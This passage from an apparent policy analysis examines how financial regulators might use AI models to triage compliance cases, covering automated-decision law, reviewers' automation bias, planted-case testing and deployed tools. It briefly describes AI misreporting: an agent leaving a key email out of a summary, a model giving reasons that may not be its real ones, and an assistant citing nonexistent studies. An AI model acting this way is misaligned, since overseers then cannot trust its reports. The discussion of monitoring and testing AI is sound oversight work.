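Other improvements cost less. A system that must choose one topic will tend to choose the main one, so the regulator can instead ask it a separate yes-or-no question about each sensitive category. The system can then label the complaint as being about both a password and possible abuse. Ordinary software can also apply rules to the bank's records. A rule that escalates complaints from customers over 80 whose contact details changed in the past two months would have caught this one without any analysis of its text, but it would also have escalated complaints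 from many customers who had only moved house. Customers can also ask for a person themselves, although someone under a relative's control may not dare to.

The regulator should be wary of labels that firms supply, because a firm that wants less scrutiny has a reason to call a complaint routine. Reviewers of the audit sample should therefore check the label as well as the verdict. In this case the verdict on the instructions was correct, so an audit that scored only verdicts would have counted it as a success.

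### What the law keeps for people

Mills suggests that the FCA automate "routine, lower-risk processes", but the regulator must still decide what is routine. The law settles part of that question, though less than the phrase "human in the loop" might suggest.

| Rule | Who has to follow it | What it keeps for people | Does it cover a decision to take no action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), since 2018 | Firms and public bodies, including regulators | Decisions that seriously affect an individual, with exceptions | Only if the inaction itself seriously affects the individual |
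| Article 14 of the EU AI Act, from December 2027 for the uses in Annex III | Mainly providers of high-risk systems; organisations that use them have related duties | The ability to oversee and override the system | Not specifically |
| Article 20(6) of the EU's Digital Services Act, since 2024 | Online platforms, except most small ones | Supervision of decisions on users' complaints | Yes |
| Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, since 2026 | Firms and public bodies, including regulators | Human intervention on request after a significant automated decision | Same limit as for Article 22 |
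| The UK's Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 | The FCA | Decisions to issue formal notices | Not when the FCA simply closes a case |
| ACUS's work on algorithmic tools | US federal agencies, as advice | Nothing that binds them | It covers detection, which includes sorting cases |

Article 22 gives individuals the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the right applies only if the decision is about an individual, rests solely on automated processing, and has legal or similarly significant effects. A bank whose chatbot is flagged by a regulator's model can't rely on the article because it isn't an individual, but an adviser facing a ban could.

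Article 22 of the GDPR has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. A parliament could therefore let a regulator automate some decisions about individuals, provided that the law included suitable safeguards. The GDPR's introductory recitals give monitoring for fraud and tax evasion as examples of what a law could authorise. They also say that such automated decisions should not concern a child, but Article 22 doesn't mention children. Recitals help courts interpret the regulation but are not binding on their own.

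### The credit score that counted as a decision

An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having a person sign whatever the software recommends. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dealt with a similar problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving a negative report from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA for her data. It told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the details secret and argued that it only supplied information, while its customers made the decisions.

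The CJEU rejected that argument. Had it succeeded, nobody would have owed OQ an explanation, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision and the lender could not have explained a calculation it had never seen. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the court relied on evidence that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases", and warned that treating the score as a "preparatory act" would let companies get round Article 22. A score therefore counts as an automated decision when, in the words quoted by the law firm Michalsons, a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or end a contract. The CJEU sent the case back to the German court to decide whether a national exemption allowed the scoring.

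On the day of the judgment, Hamburg's data protection commissioner issued an opinion, summarised in DataGuidance's *Hamburg*, that compared credit agencies with AI systems that prepare decisions for somebody else to make. A regulator that bought verdicts from a software company and nearly always followed them would be in much the same position as OQ's lender. If the regulator ran its own model, there would be no third party and a court would have to extend the judgment's reasoning to cover it, but the regulator still couldn't assume that an official's signature was enough to make the decision a human one.

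In the million-output example, only 15% of the flags are real breaches, so careful reviewers would reject most of them, and a flag would not settle the outcome "in almost all cases". A pass always settles it, because the case closes without human review. By the court's reasoning, the supervising model therefore comes closer to deciding when it clears a case than when it flags one. Article 22 still might not apply. A customer whose complaint is closed this way may lose money, but she would have to show that the closure affected her about as seriously as a refused loan.

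### Oversight without a human decision

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, override them and stop them. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but neither article requires a person to make every decision.

The duties were due to apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published nine days before that date, postponed them. National Law Review gives the new date as 2 December 2027. The duties will then cover a bank's credit-scoring system, but probably not a financial regulator's model for checking chatbot advice, unless the regulator also uses it for something on the list.

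Article 6 of the AI Act exempts a system from the high-risk category if it only performs a preparatory task and poses no significant risk, unless it profiles individuals. A provider might therefore describe a triage tool as preparatory and avoid the duty of human oversight, even though a court could follow the SCHUFA ruling and find that the tool's output is a decision under the GDPR.

The Digital Services Act deals more directly with inaction. Users can complain when a platform removes their post or leaves up a post they reported. Article 20(6) requires platforms to decide these complaints under the supervision of qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means". Article 20(6) doesn't bind regulators, and software can still make the first decision alone. But the Act gives people the right to challenge an automated decision to take no action, which few other rules do.

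### British and American limits

In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. Organisations can now automate most significant decisions about individuals, as long as they tell the person, let them respond, and offer human intervention and a way to contest the result. The limits are stricter for sensitive data such as health records. A decision counts as automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement", so it may still count if a supervisor signs it without reading it. British courts may consider the SCHUFA ruling but don't have to follow it.

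A public body also needs legal authority to hand over its decisions. The Financial Services and Markets Act lets the FCA pass its functions to committees, officers and staff, and a model is none of these. For formal notices, such as one proposing to ban the adviser, the Act requires at least one of the decision-makers to have had no direct part in establishing the evidence. A model can draft the notice, but people must decide whether to issue it.

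Parliament can let a computer make decisions that would otherwise be reserved for people. The Social Security Act 1998 does this for benefit decisions, provided an official is responsible for the computer's operation. The FCA has no comparable general power. Its procedure for notices protects the people and firms it proposes to act against, but it doesn't stop a model from closing the 84-year-old customer's case, because closing that case requires no notice.

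American law leaves agencies even more room to let a model decide not to act. Since *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), US courts have presumed that they can't review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. If a model made that decision badly, the people harmed usually couldn't challenge it in court. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) made a formal recommendation in December 2024, after a project that covered the detection, investigation and prosecution of violations. Its advice therefore extends to tools that sort cases, but agencies don't have to follow it.

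EU data protection law is an exception to this pattern. OQ went to court because a data regulator had refused to act on her complaint, and SCL's *CJEU rules that two data processing practices by credit information agencies* (2023) reports that the parallel SCHUFA cases also challenged such refusals. The CJEU held in the parallel cases that national courts must be able to review the substance of a data regulator's decision on a complaint. A data regulator that used AI to dismiss complaints would have to defend the results in court. Financial regulators don't automatically have the same duty.

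### When does advice become a decision?

The law sets few limits on what AI may prepare, so much depends on whether preparation can be kept separate from judgement. Mills thinks it can, and would leave decisions on intervention and enforcement to human supervisors. The FCA takes a similar approach in its 2026/27 work programme. Digital Watch's *FCA outlines AI-driven plan to modernise financial regulation* reports that the regulator plans to use generative AI to review documents while keeping human decision-making central.

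Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, doubt that decisions reserved for people will stay with them. They argue that there may be little difference between an AI that makes decisions and one that provides crucial advice, particularly if its operators can't understand how it represents the financial system. They also expect AI to spread "by stealth", without anyone having to decide that it should take over. It does well on tasks with plenty of data and stable rules, officials come to trust it, and the savings encourage them to use it for harder tasks.

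The property-bond advertisement shows how advice can become decisive. An agent reads the advertisement, the product terms and 40 complaints, then gives a supervisor a one-page summary and a draft letter. The summary mentions that the terms describe the 8% return as a target, but leaves out an email in which the firm offered to correct the headline. The supervisor reads every word and thinks carefully before signing, but she bases her judgement on facts the agent chose.

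This objection applies to human assistants too. Ministers and senior regulators sign papers that junior staff prepare, and the law usually treats the decision as theirs. The comparison is fair up to a point. A supervisor can ask a junior colleague why she left out the email, and her answer will probably reflect what happened. A language model can also give a reason, but it may not be the real one. A flaw in how the model selects material could also affect every firm's file, as a lenient prompt could.

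Danielsson and Uthemann worry mainly about relying on AI for advice during rare financial crises. They expect it to work well in day-to-day supervision, in which they include consumer protection, because data are ample, rules mostly stay fixed and mistakes do little damage. Their view supports using AI on ordinary chatbot errors. But a mistake that does little damage to the financial system can still end an adviser's career, so sensitive cases need protection even within the area where they consider AI suitable.

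The distinction between a model's advice and a person's decision seems most defensible when the supervisor can realistically examine the evidence and reach a different result from the model's. To do so, the supervisor needs access to the original documents, enough time to read them and the authority to disagree. How often reviewers actually disagree with a model has to be measured.

### Reasons, appeals and a named official

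Danielsson and Uthemann ask who is accountable when a regulator's AI provides crucial input, and how a firm can challenge the result. One answer is to record the reasons for each decision. The FCA already has to give reasons in its formal notices. If the supervisor has to cite the clause in the product terms rather than the model's verdict, a colleague can check whether the clause supports the decision. This safeguard is much weaker if the agent also writes the reasons. In sensitive cases, the regulator could have the supervisor record a provisional view of the original evidence before opening the agent's draft.

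An appeal can correct errors that the supervisor didn't notice. Firms and individuals can take many FCA decisions to the Upper Tribunal, an independent court. Danielsson and Uthemann warn that a regulator's AI may not be able to explain its reasoning to judges, but the tribunal doesn't always need that explanation. If the dispute is about whether a promotion was misleading, the tribunal can read the advertisement and the terms and decide. The explanation matters more if the firm argues that the regulator singled it out, because then the dispute is about how the model chose its cases.

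Appeals do little for people who don't know there was a decision. OQ could go to court because the data regulator had rejected her complaint in a formal decision. The 84-year-old customer may never learn that the FCA's system read her conversation with the chatbot and closed the case. Even people who do complain may not get far. Karanicolas describes automated decisions that drastically cut home-care services for patients in Arkansas and Idaho, whose early complaints went unheeded until legal organisations sued. When AI closes a case, a regulator could tell anyone who had complained to it directly and let them ask for a person to review it, much as the Digital Services Act does for people who report a post. Writing to the customers behind a million monitored outputs would be impractical, so for those cases the regulator has to rely mainly on the audit.

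A named official could answer for the result, as the FCA asks of the firms it supervises. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (November 2026) reported the FCA's reminder that a firm's obligations stay with the business and its senior managers when it uses AI agents. It is less clear who would hold that responsibility inside the regulator. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, complains that new rules require a competent person with authority but "Nobody says who exactly the person is."

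The supervisor who signs for a flagged case could be accountable for it. No one signs for the cleared cases, so someone more senior would have to answer for the routing rule, the list of sensitive categories and the misses that result. The benefits law is a precedent, since it makes an official responsible for how the computer operates rather than for each decision.

But naming an official doesn't give that person control. Mills acknowledges that accountability becomes harder to trace when models change and organisations depend on outside suppliers. Punzi and colleagues describe the same problem in recruitment, where employers may struggle to oversee a system because the company that built it lacks information about the underlying model. The official would need the authority to change the routing rule and withdraw the model, which Karanicolas also treats as essential. The official would also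 need a contract that requires the supplier to announce updates before they take effect.

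## What human reviewers do with the cases they receive

The official responsible for the routing rule must also answer for the reviewers, because their mistakes add to the model's. In the million-output example, the model sends reviewers 9,000 real breaches and 49,500 false alarms. Suppose they confirm 85% of the real breaches and 10% of the false alarms.

| | Reviewers confirm | Reviewers reject | Total |
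|---|---|---|---|
| Real breach | 7,650 | 1,350 | 9,000 |
| False alarm | 4,950 | 44,550 | 49,500 |
| Total | 12,600 | 45,900 | 58,500 |

The model flags 90% of the 10,000 breaches, but the reviewers confirm only 7,650, or 76.5% of the total. They wrongly dismiss 1,350 breaches, more than the 1,000 the model misses. They also reject nine-tenths of the false alarms, and no regulator could act on the flags if they didn't. But 39% of the findings they confirm are still wrong.

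These rates are assumptions, and a regulator would struggle to find measured ones. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that outside testers have planted failures in AI agents' work to see what AI monitors miss, but that nobody has published a comparable test of the people who review what the monitors flag. Most of the evidence therefore comes from related tasks.

### From flag to decision

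Suppose the model has flagged the chatbot's answer about the savings account. The reviewer's screen shows "Likely breach, 94%" at the top, then the model's explanation, the chatbot's answer and a link to the account terms. She can agree with one click, but to overrule the model she has to write a reason and get a manager's approval. She has 96 cases to finish in an eight-hour day, which leaves five minutes for each.

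This arrangement encourages the reviewer to agree with the model. *Automation bias* is a person's tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking, and *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error that result. In an error of commission, the reviewer follows wrong advice and confirms a false alarm. In an error of omission, she overlooks something the machine didn't flag. For example, the model flags a misquoted fee, and she doesn't notice that the same answer recommends an unsuitable loan. The model's 94% figure can also *anchor* her, so that she starts from it and adjusts too little. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which people anchored on a risk score. The score didn't make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in them.

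The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggested annotations. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. A regulator could ask reviewers for a written reason whether they agree or disagree with the AI, so that neither answer is quicker to give.

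The closest thing to a trial of the reviewer's job comes from advertising. Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide*, studied people who check AI-made video adverts after AI judges have listed possible faults. When reviewers could see the judges' findings, a majority of them marked the product as wrong in 58% of scenes. Two reviewers later checked the same 60 adverts with the findings hidden, and marked the product as wrong in 26% of scenes on average. One of them had also taken part in the first round, and went from marking 57% of scenes with the findings to 19% without them two weeks later.

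This very large effect could mean that the judge found real faults that people overlook, or that people copied its mistakes. Reviewers accepted 75% of the judge's findings about the product, although only 46% of its flags were right on a separate set of scenes that people had labelled without seeing its output. Agarwaal and colleagues think the adverts in the main round probably had more faults, which would make more of the flags correct, so they can't say how much of the acceptance was misplaced trust. But reviewers didn't accept every flag, and rejected 153 of the 187 from the judge that checked pronunciation.

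A reviewer can also distrust the model and still repeat its bias. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose between two applicants for a job or loan 12 times. A third of them had no AI, a third had recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had recommendations from a "generic" AI that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told those using the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

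The professionals followed the fair and generic AIs equally often. Even when the AI gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The recommendations still affected how many men and women they chose. Without AI, the professionals favoured women. With the fair AI that preference disappeared, and with the generic AI they favoured men. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as aversion to algorithms rather than automation bias, since people tended to override the AI in favour of their own preferences. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports a University of Washington experiment in which people shortlisting equally qualified candidates followed the bias of simulated AI recommendations much more closely than these professionals did.

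Some of the variation probably comes from who takes part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine gave paid online workers tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of. The studies that gave experts tasks from their own jobs found much weaker bias or none, which is encouraging for a regulator whose reviewers are experienced supervisors. However, *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most controlled studies use artificial checking tasks, and their participants haven't already reviewed dozens of cases that day.

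Even careful reviewers can miss errors if they check the wrong thing. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people oversaw AI agents whose work contained planted defects that produced no visible error, such as a total that failed to subtract refunds. Participants produced evidence that could have revealed the defect in only 35 of 71 attempts, and some who had the evidence still missed it. A supervisor could likewise confirm that the chatbot quoted the right interest rate but never read the withdrawal clause.

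### Long queues and rare breaches

Reviewers' attention may also fade during a session. In Agarwaal and colleagues' study, one reviewer saw the same adverts with and without the model's findings on screen. Without the findings, this reviewer marked the product as wrong in 25% of scenes in the first 20 adverts, 21% in the next 20 and 12% in the last 20, and median review time fell from 4.4 minutes to 1.5. With the findings, the figures were fairly steady at 61%, 50% and 59%. This is an exploratory analysis of one person, but the pattern is awkward for a regulator because the findings seem to keep a tired reviewer working, and a tired reviewer is presumably least able to reject a wrong finding.

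Some reviewers will cope with the volume by handing cases to AI. McClune cites a 404 Media report that several of the hundreds of contractors who grade AI answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for having AI do the grading. A reviewer who pastes a flagged case into a chatbot adds another model to the review without telling anyone, and that model may make the same errors as the supervising model.

People are also more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people searching cluttered images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. The explanation, that people who rarely find anything give up sooner, could also apply to reading conversations, though that is a different task. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) argues that overseers face a related difficulty because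 organisations use an AI system only if it is good at its task, which makes its remaining errors hard to detect.

In the flagged queue, 15% of cases are real breaches, so a reviewer sees about 15 a day. In the audit sample of cleared cases, only one in 940 is a breach. If a supervisor reads 10,000 of these cases, about 11 will be breaches. If she misses 30% of those breaches, the regulator will estimate that the model missed about 700 when it missed 1,000.

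### Where people do better than the model

In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when people alone outperformed the AI, but adding a person tended to make results worse when the AI was better. Human review is therefore most likely to help on the types of case where supervisors are better judges than the model, which a regulator can identify by testing both on the same files.

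The advertising study shows how much this can vary within a single job. Reviewers working unaided struggled to match the AI judges' findings on the product, but they found most of the problems in the adverts' scripts themselves. People marked a script problem in 88 reviews. In 60 of those, they would not have been asked about the script if the system had skipped that question whenever its AI judge passed the script.

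People can also have information that the model lacks. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* mentions child-welfare staff who corrected wrong advice from an algorithm. Such staff may have spoken to a family or heard a caller's tone, and a bank supervisor may know from last week's visit that the bank is already repaying customers. This is a good reason to let reviewers contact firms and open old files, which takes more than five minutes a case.

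But people often wrongly believe they know something relevant that the model doesn't. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment said in interviews that they were better than AI at judging an applicant's particular circumstances, yet most would have earned more in the experiment by always following either AI. They also complained that they got no feedback on whether their decisions were right, and without feedback a reviewer can't learn when to trust her own hunches. When reviewers overrule the model because of a fact it didn't have, a regulator can ask them to write that fact down. If the fact is true and relevant, the model may need access to it. If reviewers keep writing "experience" instead, somebody should check those cases.

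### The case against requiring a human

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues that requirements for human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. The requirement still reassures the public and lets an agency adopt a tool that it could not otherwise defend, without fixing the tool's faults. When something goes wrong, the agency can blame the reviewer, who had little power to prevent it.

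The million-output example shows why this argument is serious. The reviewers above wrongly confirm 10% of false alarms, but the promise that "a person approves every finding" would still be true if they confirmed 90%. That promise may persuade a board to approve the system, even though it gives the board no information about the reviewers' accuracy.

This doesn't justify removing the reviewers, since acting on every flag would produce 49,500 wrong findings. Green proposes reversing the burden of proof, so that an agency would have to show that the tool is suitable and that the planned oversight works before using either. Walter (2023) similarly recommends relying on human monitors only where there is proof that they prevent harm in the case at hand. This seems right, except that some people, such as the adviser facing a ban, are owed a human decision for reasons other than accuracy, and would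 still be owed one if reviewers were shown to add little accuracy.

Financial officials have similar doubts about human review. In May 2026, Risk.net's *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* reported that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial rules internationally, thought human checks on individual outputs were inadequate for managing generative AI. They wanted firms to assign responsibility for the whole process. In June, Breeden's (2026) Bank of England speech, *Agents of change*, called it "unlikely to be realistic" to rely on a human in the loop for everything AI agents do. Firms had told the Bank of England (2026) much the same at its roundtables, and several wanted more emphasis on testing and on guardrails around a system's outcomes. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*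 (2026) record a view that keeping a human in the loop may become "increasingly strained".

Much of this objection is about volume and speed, which triage addresses by sending people only 6% of cases. That doesn't answer Green's question about whether they decide those cases well. The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reports that the FSB still asked firms, in its final guidance in October, for more intensive oversight of higher-risk uses and clear triggers for human approval.

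### Judging before seeing the verdict

The best-supported remedy for automation bias is to have reviewers decide before they see the AI's answer. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which people who had to commit to an answer first relied less on the AI's recommendation. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software built and tested by AI, proposes that reviewers record their judgement before seeing the AI's.

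The regulator can also use the record to measure the bias directly. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, describes counting the cases in which a person's first answer was right and the machine's wrong answer replaced it. Suppose a supervisor reads 1,000 false alarms and at first calls 950 of them acceptable. She then sees the flags and changes 60 of those 950 to breaches, so the flags have led her to reverse 6.3% of her correct judgements. The regulator can use the same record to count how often a flag alerted her to a breach she had overlooked. Those gains could easily be larger than the losses, and permanently hiding the model's verdict would forfeit them.

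If a triage system sends people only the cases it flags, the reviewer knows the AI's verdict as soon as a case arrives. To hide the verdict, the regulator has to mix in cases the AI cleared. Adding an audit sample of 10,000 cleared cases to the 58,500 flagged ones would help a little, but a reviewer who assumed every case was flagged would still be right 85% of the time. Even odds would require as many cleared cases as flagged ones, which would double the staff needed.

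The order in which the screen shows information is easier to change than the mix of cases. Explanations from the model are a doubtful remedy for over-reliance. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that they can increase it, and that they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with working the case out alone. The Parliament Magazine describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. For the savings account, the screen should therefore show the chatbot's sentence beside the withdrawal clause so that the reviewer can compare them. A fluent paragraph on why the answer breaches the rules would not let the reviewer check that claim.

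### What an overrule rate means

The FSB's June 2026 consultation advised firms to track how often people override AI and to investigate reviewers who approve everything. It also suggested investigating overrides so frequent that they point to a fault in the system. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* says more bluntly that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate isn't reviewing.

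In the million-output example, 85% of flags are false alarms. The reviewers overrule 78% of flags, which is high but still slightly too low. If they overruled only 20%, they would be confirming at least 37,800 false alarms. A regulator usually learns how many flags are false from the reviewers, so without another source it can't tell a good model from an inattentive reviewer. The table shows two hypothetical teams with the same overrule rate.

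| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Flags reviewed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| False alarms among them | 50 | 300 |
| False alarms rejected | 45 | 45 |
| Real breaches rejected | 5 | 5 |
| Overrule rate | 5% | 5% |
| Planted false alarms rejected | 36 of 40 | 6 of 40 |

Team A has a good model and reads the cases. Team B has a poor model and mostly clicks "agree". The regulator takes 40 outputs that experts agree are acceptable, attaches a false verdict of "breach" and slips them into the queue. It can tell the teams apart only by the last row, because it doesn't know the figures in the second.

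Airports have long tested luggage screeners the same way, by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* proposes that AI companies plant flaws across all agent activity and count those that neither monitors nor people catch. A regulator would need to plant breaches as well as false alarms, because if it planted only false alarms, a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting every flag. It should also plant breaches among the audit cases. If supervisors catch 70% of those, the regulator can divide the number of real breaches they find by 0.7 to correct for the ones they missed, provided the planted cases are about as hard as the real ones.

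Planting 2% extra cases in the flagged queue would add 1,170 cases and about 98 hours of review a year. Each of three reviewers would get 390 of them, enough for a fairly precise score. Forty cases are enough to distinguish the two teams, but a reviewer who rejects 36 of 40 could have a true rejection rate anywhere from about 77% to 96%. The planted cases have to look real, so old files with settled answers are better than invented ones, and software must remove them before a letter goes to a bank.

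Overrule rates can also change while the tool stays the same. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites Stevenson's research on Kentucky judges who adjusted their decisions to a new risk tool but later returned to their old habits. A high overrule rate doesn't prove good oversight either. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment went against clear recommendations almost half the time, but the generic AI's bias still affected their decisions.

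### Second reviewers and smaller caseloads

A second reviewer can catch the first one's mistakes. The table applies the 85% and 10% rates to several arrangements, on the assumption that reviewers err independently and take five minutes per reading.

| Arrangement | Breaches caught | Wrong findings | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 7,650 | 4,950 | 4,875 hours |
| A second reviewer must agree with each finding | 6,503 | 495 | 5,925 hours |
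| The same, but a third reviewer settles disagreements | 7,478 | 941 | 6,392 hours |
| Two reviewers read every flag and a third settles disagreements | 8,453 | 1,386 | 10,684 hours |

The third arrangement seems to offer the best trade-off. It takes about 1,500 more hours, but removes four-fifths of the wrong findings and loses only 172 breaches. However, it is optimistic to assume that reviewers make mistakes independently when they all see the same flag. In Agarwaal and colleagues' study, the judge's findings brought reviewers' marks closer together, so some of their agreement came from the judge. If two reviewers' mistakes on false alarms have a correlation of 0.5, both reviewers confirm 5.5% of false alarms instead of 1%, and the second arrangement leaves 2,723 wrong findings. The second reviewer should decide before seeing the model's verdict or the first reviewer's.

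A second reviewer is most useful for problems the AI judge hasn't flagged. In the advertising study, among scenes that more than one person reviewed, 90% of the product problems the judge hadn't flagged were marked by only one reviewer, compared with 12% of those it had flagged. Different people notice, or at least mark, different problems, which is an argument for having two people review the audit sample.

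The evidence for limiting caseloads is fairly weak. *Stuck on Suggestions* notes that studies disagree about whether time pressure increases automation bias. In the advertising study, reviews with the judge's findings took a median of 4.1 minutes, and the majority with findings marked the product as wrong in 65% of scenes. Unaided reviews that lasted at least 4.1 minutes did so in only 35%, so more time did not by itself make people see what the judge had pointed out. A limit still makes sense where five minutes is too short to read the documents, and planted cases late in the day would show whether reviewers' performance is declining.

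The regulator can also reduce reviewers' workload by choosing a model that is better at identifying which outputs need human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. People had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's to reach the same reliability of 76%. On a million outputs, that difference would be 96,000 cases, or 8,000 hours of review at five minutes each.

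### Whether reviewers keep their skill

Supervisors have traditionally learned by reading ordinary files. Triage removes most of those and leaves the flagged and doubtful ones. This might be good practice for experienced supervisors, who learn more from hard cases than from another correct answer about a savings rate. But new recruits who have never read a few hundred acceptable conversations may find it difficult to say what is odd about a misleading one.

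Nobody seems to have measured whether reviewers at regulators lose skill when they work with AI, but a study of doctors suggests they might. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres where doctors had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before the AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The researchers compared two periods and didn't assign doctors at random, so changes in patients or workload could explain some of the fall. The doctors also used AI during examinations, whereas a reviewer judges a case after the model has processed it. Still, a drop of that size within months is a reason to test supervisors' skill rather than assume they will keep it.

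*Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends scheduled practice without AI and regular tests of how many planted faults a reviewer catches unaided. A regulator could use the audit sample for this. If each reviewer spent a tenth of her time reading randomly chosen conversations without seeing the AI's verdicts, she would see ordinary cases again. For three reviewers, that is 480 hours a year, or 5,760 cases. These reviewers or their successors will also have to provide the reference verdicts for testing the next model, and they can't do that well if they have learned what a breach looks like from the previous model.

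## What regulators have deployed and what measured triage has achieved

Regulators can't yet learn much from one another about how reviewers cope alongside a supervising model. Most of their AI tools summarise or search documents that firms submit, and a few look for breaches in public material. Better measurements of triage come from breast-cancer screening and tax audits, where researchers have counted some of the cases the system got wrong.

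### Tools that read firms' documents

Prenio (2025), in *Starting with the basics*, surveyed 42 financial authorities for the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements. Between January and March 2025, 32 of them were experimenting with, developing or using generative AI for supervision, but only 12 were already using it. All 42 belong to a network that shares experience of supervisory technology, so the rates among financial authorities in general are probably lower.

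Supervisors mostly used the tools for clerical work, such as drafting inspection reports and letters or summarising and translating filings. The tools were often public products such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot. Some of the newer tools came closer to judging compliance. One authority receives long annual reports from the external auditors of many payment firms, in formats from scanned pages to slides. Its application extracts the text, and a language model summarises each report by topic and grades how far the firm complies with the rules. Supervisors use the results to decide which firms to examine next and which may need enforcement action. This is already a form of triage, since a good grade lowers a firm's priority for examination.

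Another authority was developing a tool to read banks' recovery plans, which describe how a bank would survive severe stress. The tool checks whether the required elements are there, gives reasons and flags what needs more review. Supervisors make the final assessment. A third authority was working on an application that reads the minutes of board meetings and estimates how much each director dominates the discussion. Testing the application would be hard, because supervisors who sat through the same meeting could easily disagree about who dominated it.

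All three process text written by firms or by auditors the firms pay. None assesses what a firm's AI told a customer, and Prenio gives no error rates for them. Most authorities also made their tools optional for supervisors, and only one had a generative AI application that staff had to use to complete a supervisory process. Optional use limits the harm a bad summary can do, but it also makes errors hard to count, because a supervisor who notices a mistake can ignore the summary and carry on.

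The authorities named inaccurate information and getting staff to accept AI as the two main obstacles to making it part of supervision, though some also listed more accurate information among its benefits. Prenio suggests that authorities may worry less about invented facts when a tool only supplies extra information. If so, their tolerance of such tools is weak evidence that they would accept a model that closes cases.

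In June 2025, earlier than most regulators, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave all its staff a language-model assistant called Elsa. The launch announcement listed uses such as reviewing plans for clinical trials, summarising reports of side effects and identifying high-priority targets for inspection. Choosing inspection targets is also triage, although it relies on information about products and factories rather than AI output. A month later, FDA employees told CNN that Elsa had cited studies that didn't exist. The agency's head replied that staff didn't have to use it.

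### What European supervisors plan

By late 2026, some European officials wanted AI to run whether or not a supervisor asked for it. XBRL International's *AI on autopilot* summarises a proposal by Björn Fastabend, who heads the unit that collects machine-readable financial reports at BaFin, Germany's financial regulator. AI would analyse every new filing as it arrived, compare the firm with its peers and flag outliers before a supervisor opened the file. Statistical software would find what is unusual, and a language model would explain why it matters.

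Fastabend expects some of the flags to be false and suggests that a second "fact-check AI" could catch them. That would help, at least where the two models don't share an error, but it wouldn't catch problems the first model missed, because the second model would check only the first one's findings. Fastabend also wants people to make the decisions and a full audit trail for any finding that leads to action, but neither safeguard would apply to a filing with no findings. This is one official's proposal, and BaFin has not deployed such a system.

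Other European bodies are also at the planning stage. Paperjam's *L'IA bouscule à son tour les régulateurs financiers européens* reports that the executive directors of the EU's securities-markets authority and its new anti-money-laundering authority discussed their ambitions for AI and the obstacles to them at a Paris conference in November 2026.

In its 2026/27 work programme, the FCA plans to use generative AI to improve how it triages information from firms, according to PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up* (2026). Digital Watch reports that the programme also includes an internal tool to speed up authorisations and a test of automated data-sharing. The agents described in the chief executive's October draft speech would also combine a firm's returns with the FCA's intelligence about it, according to EconoTimes. People would still judge matters such as possible market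 manipulation by AI and risks to the wider financial system.

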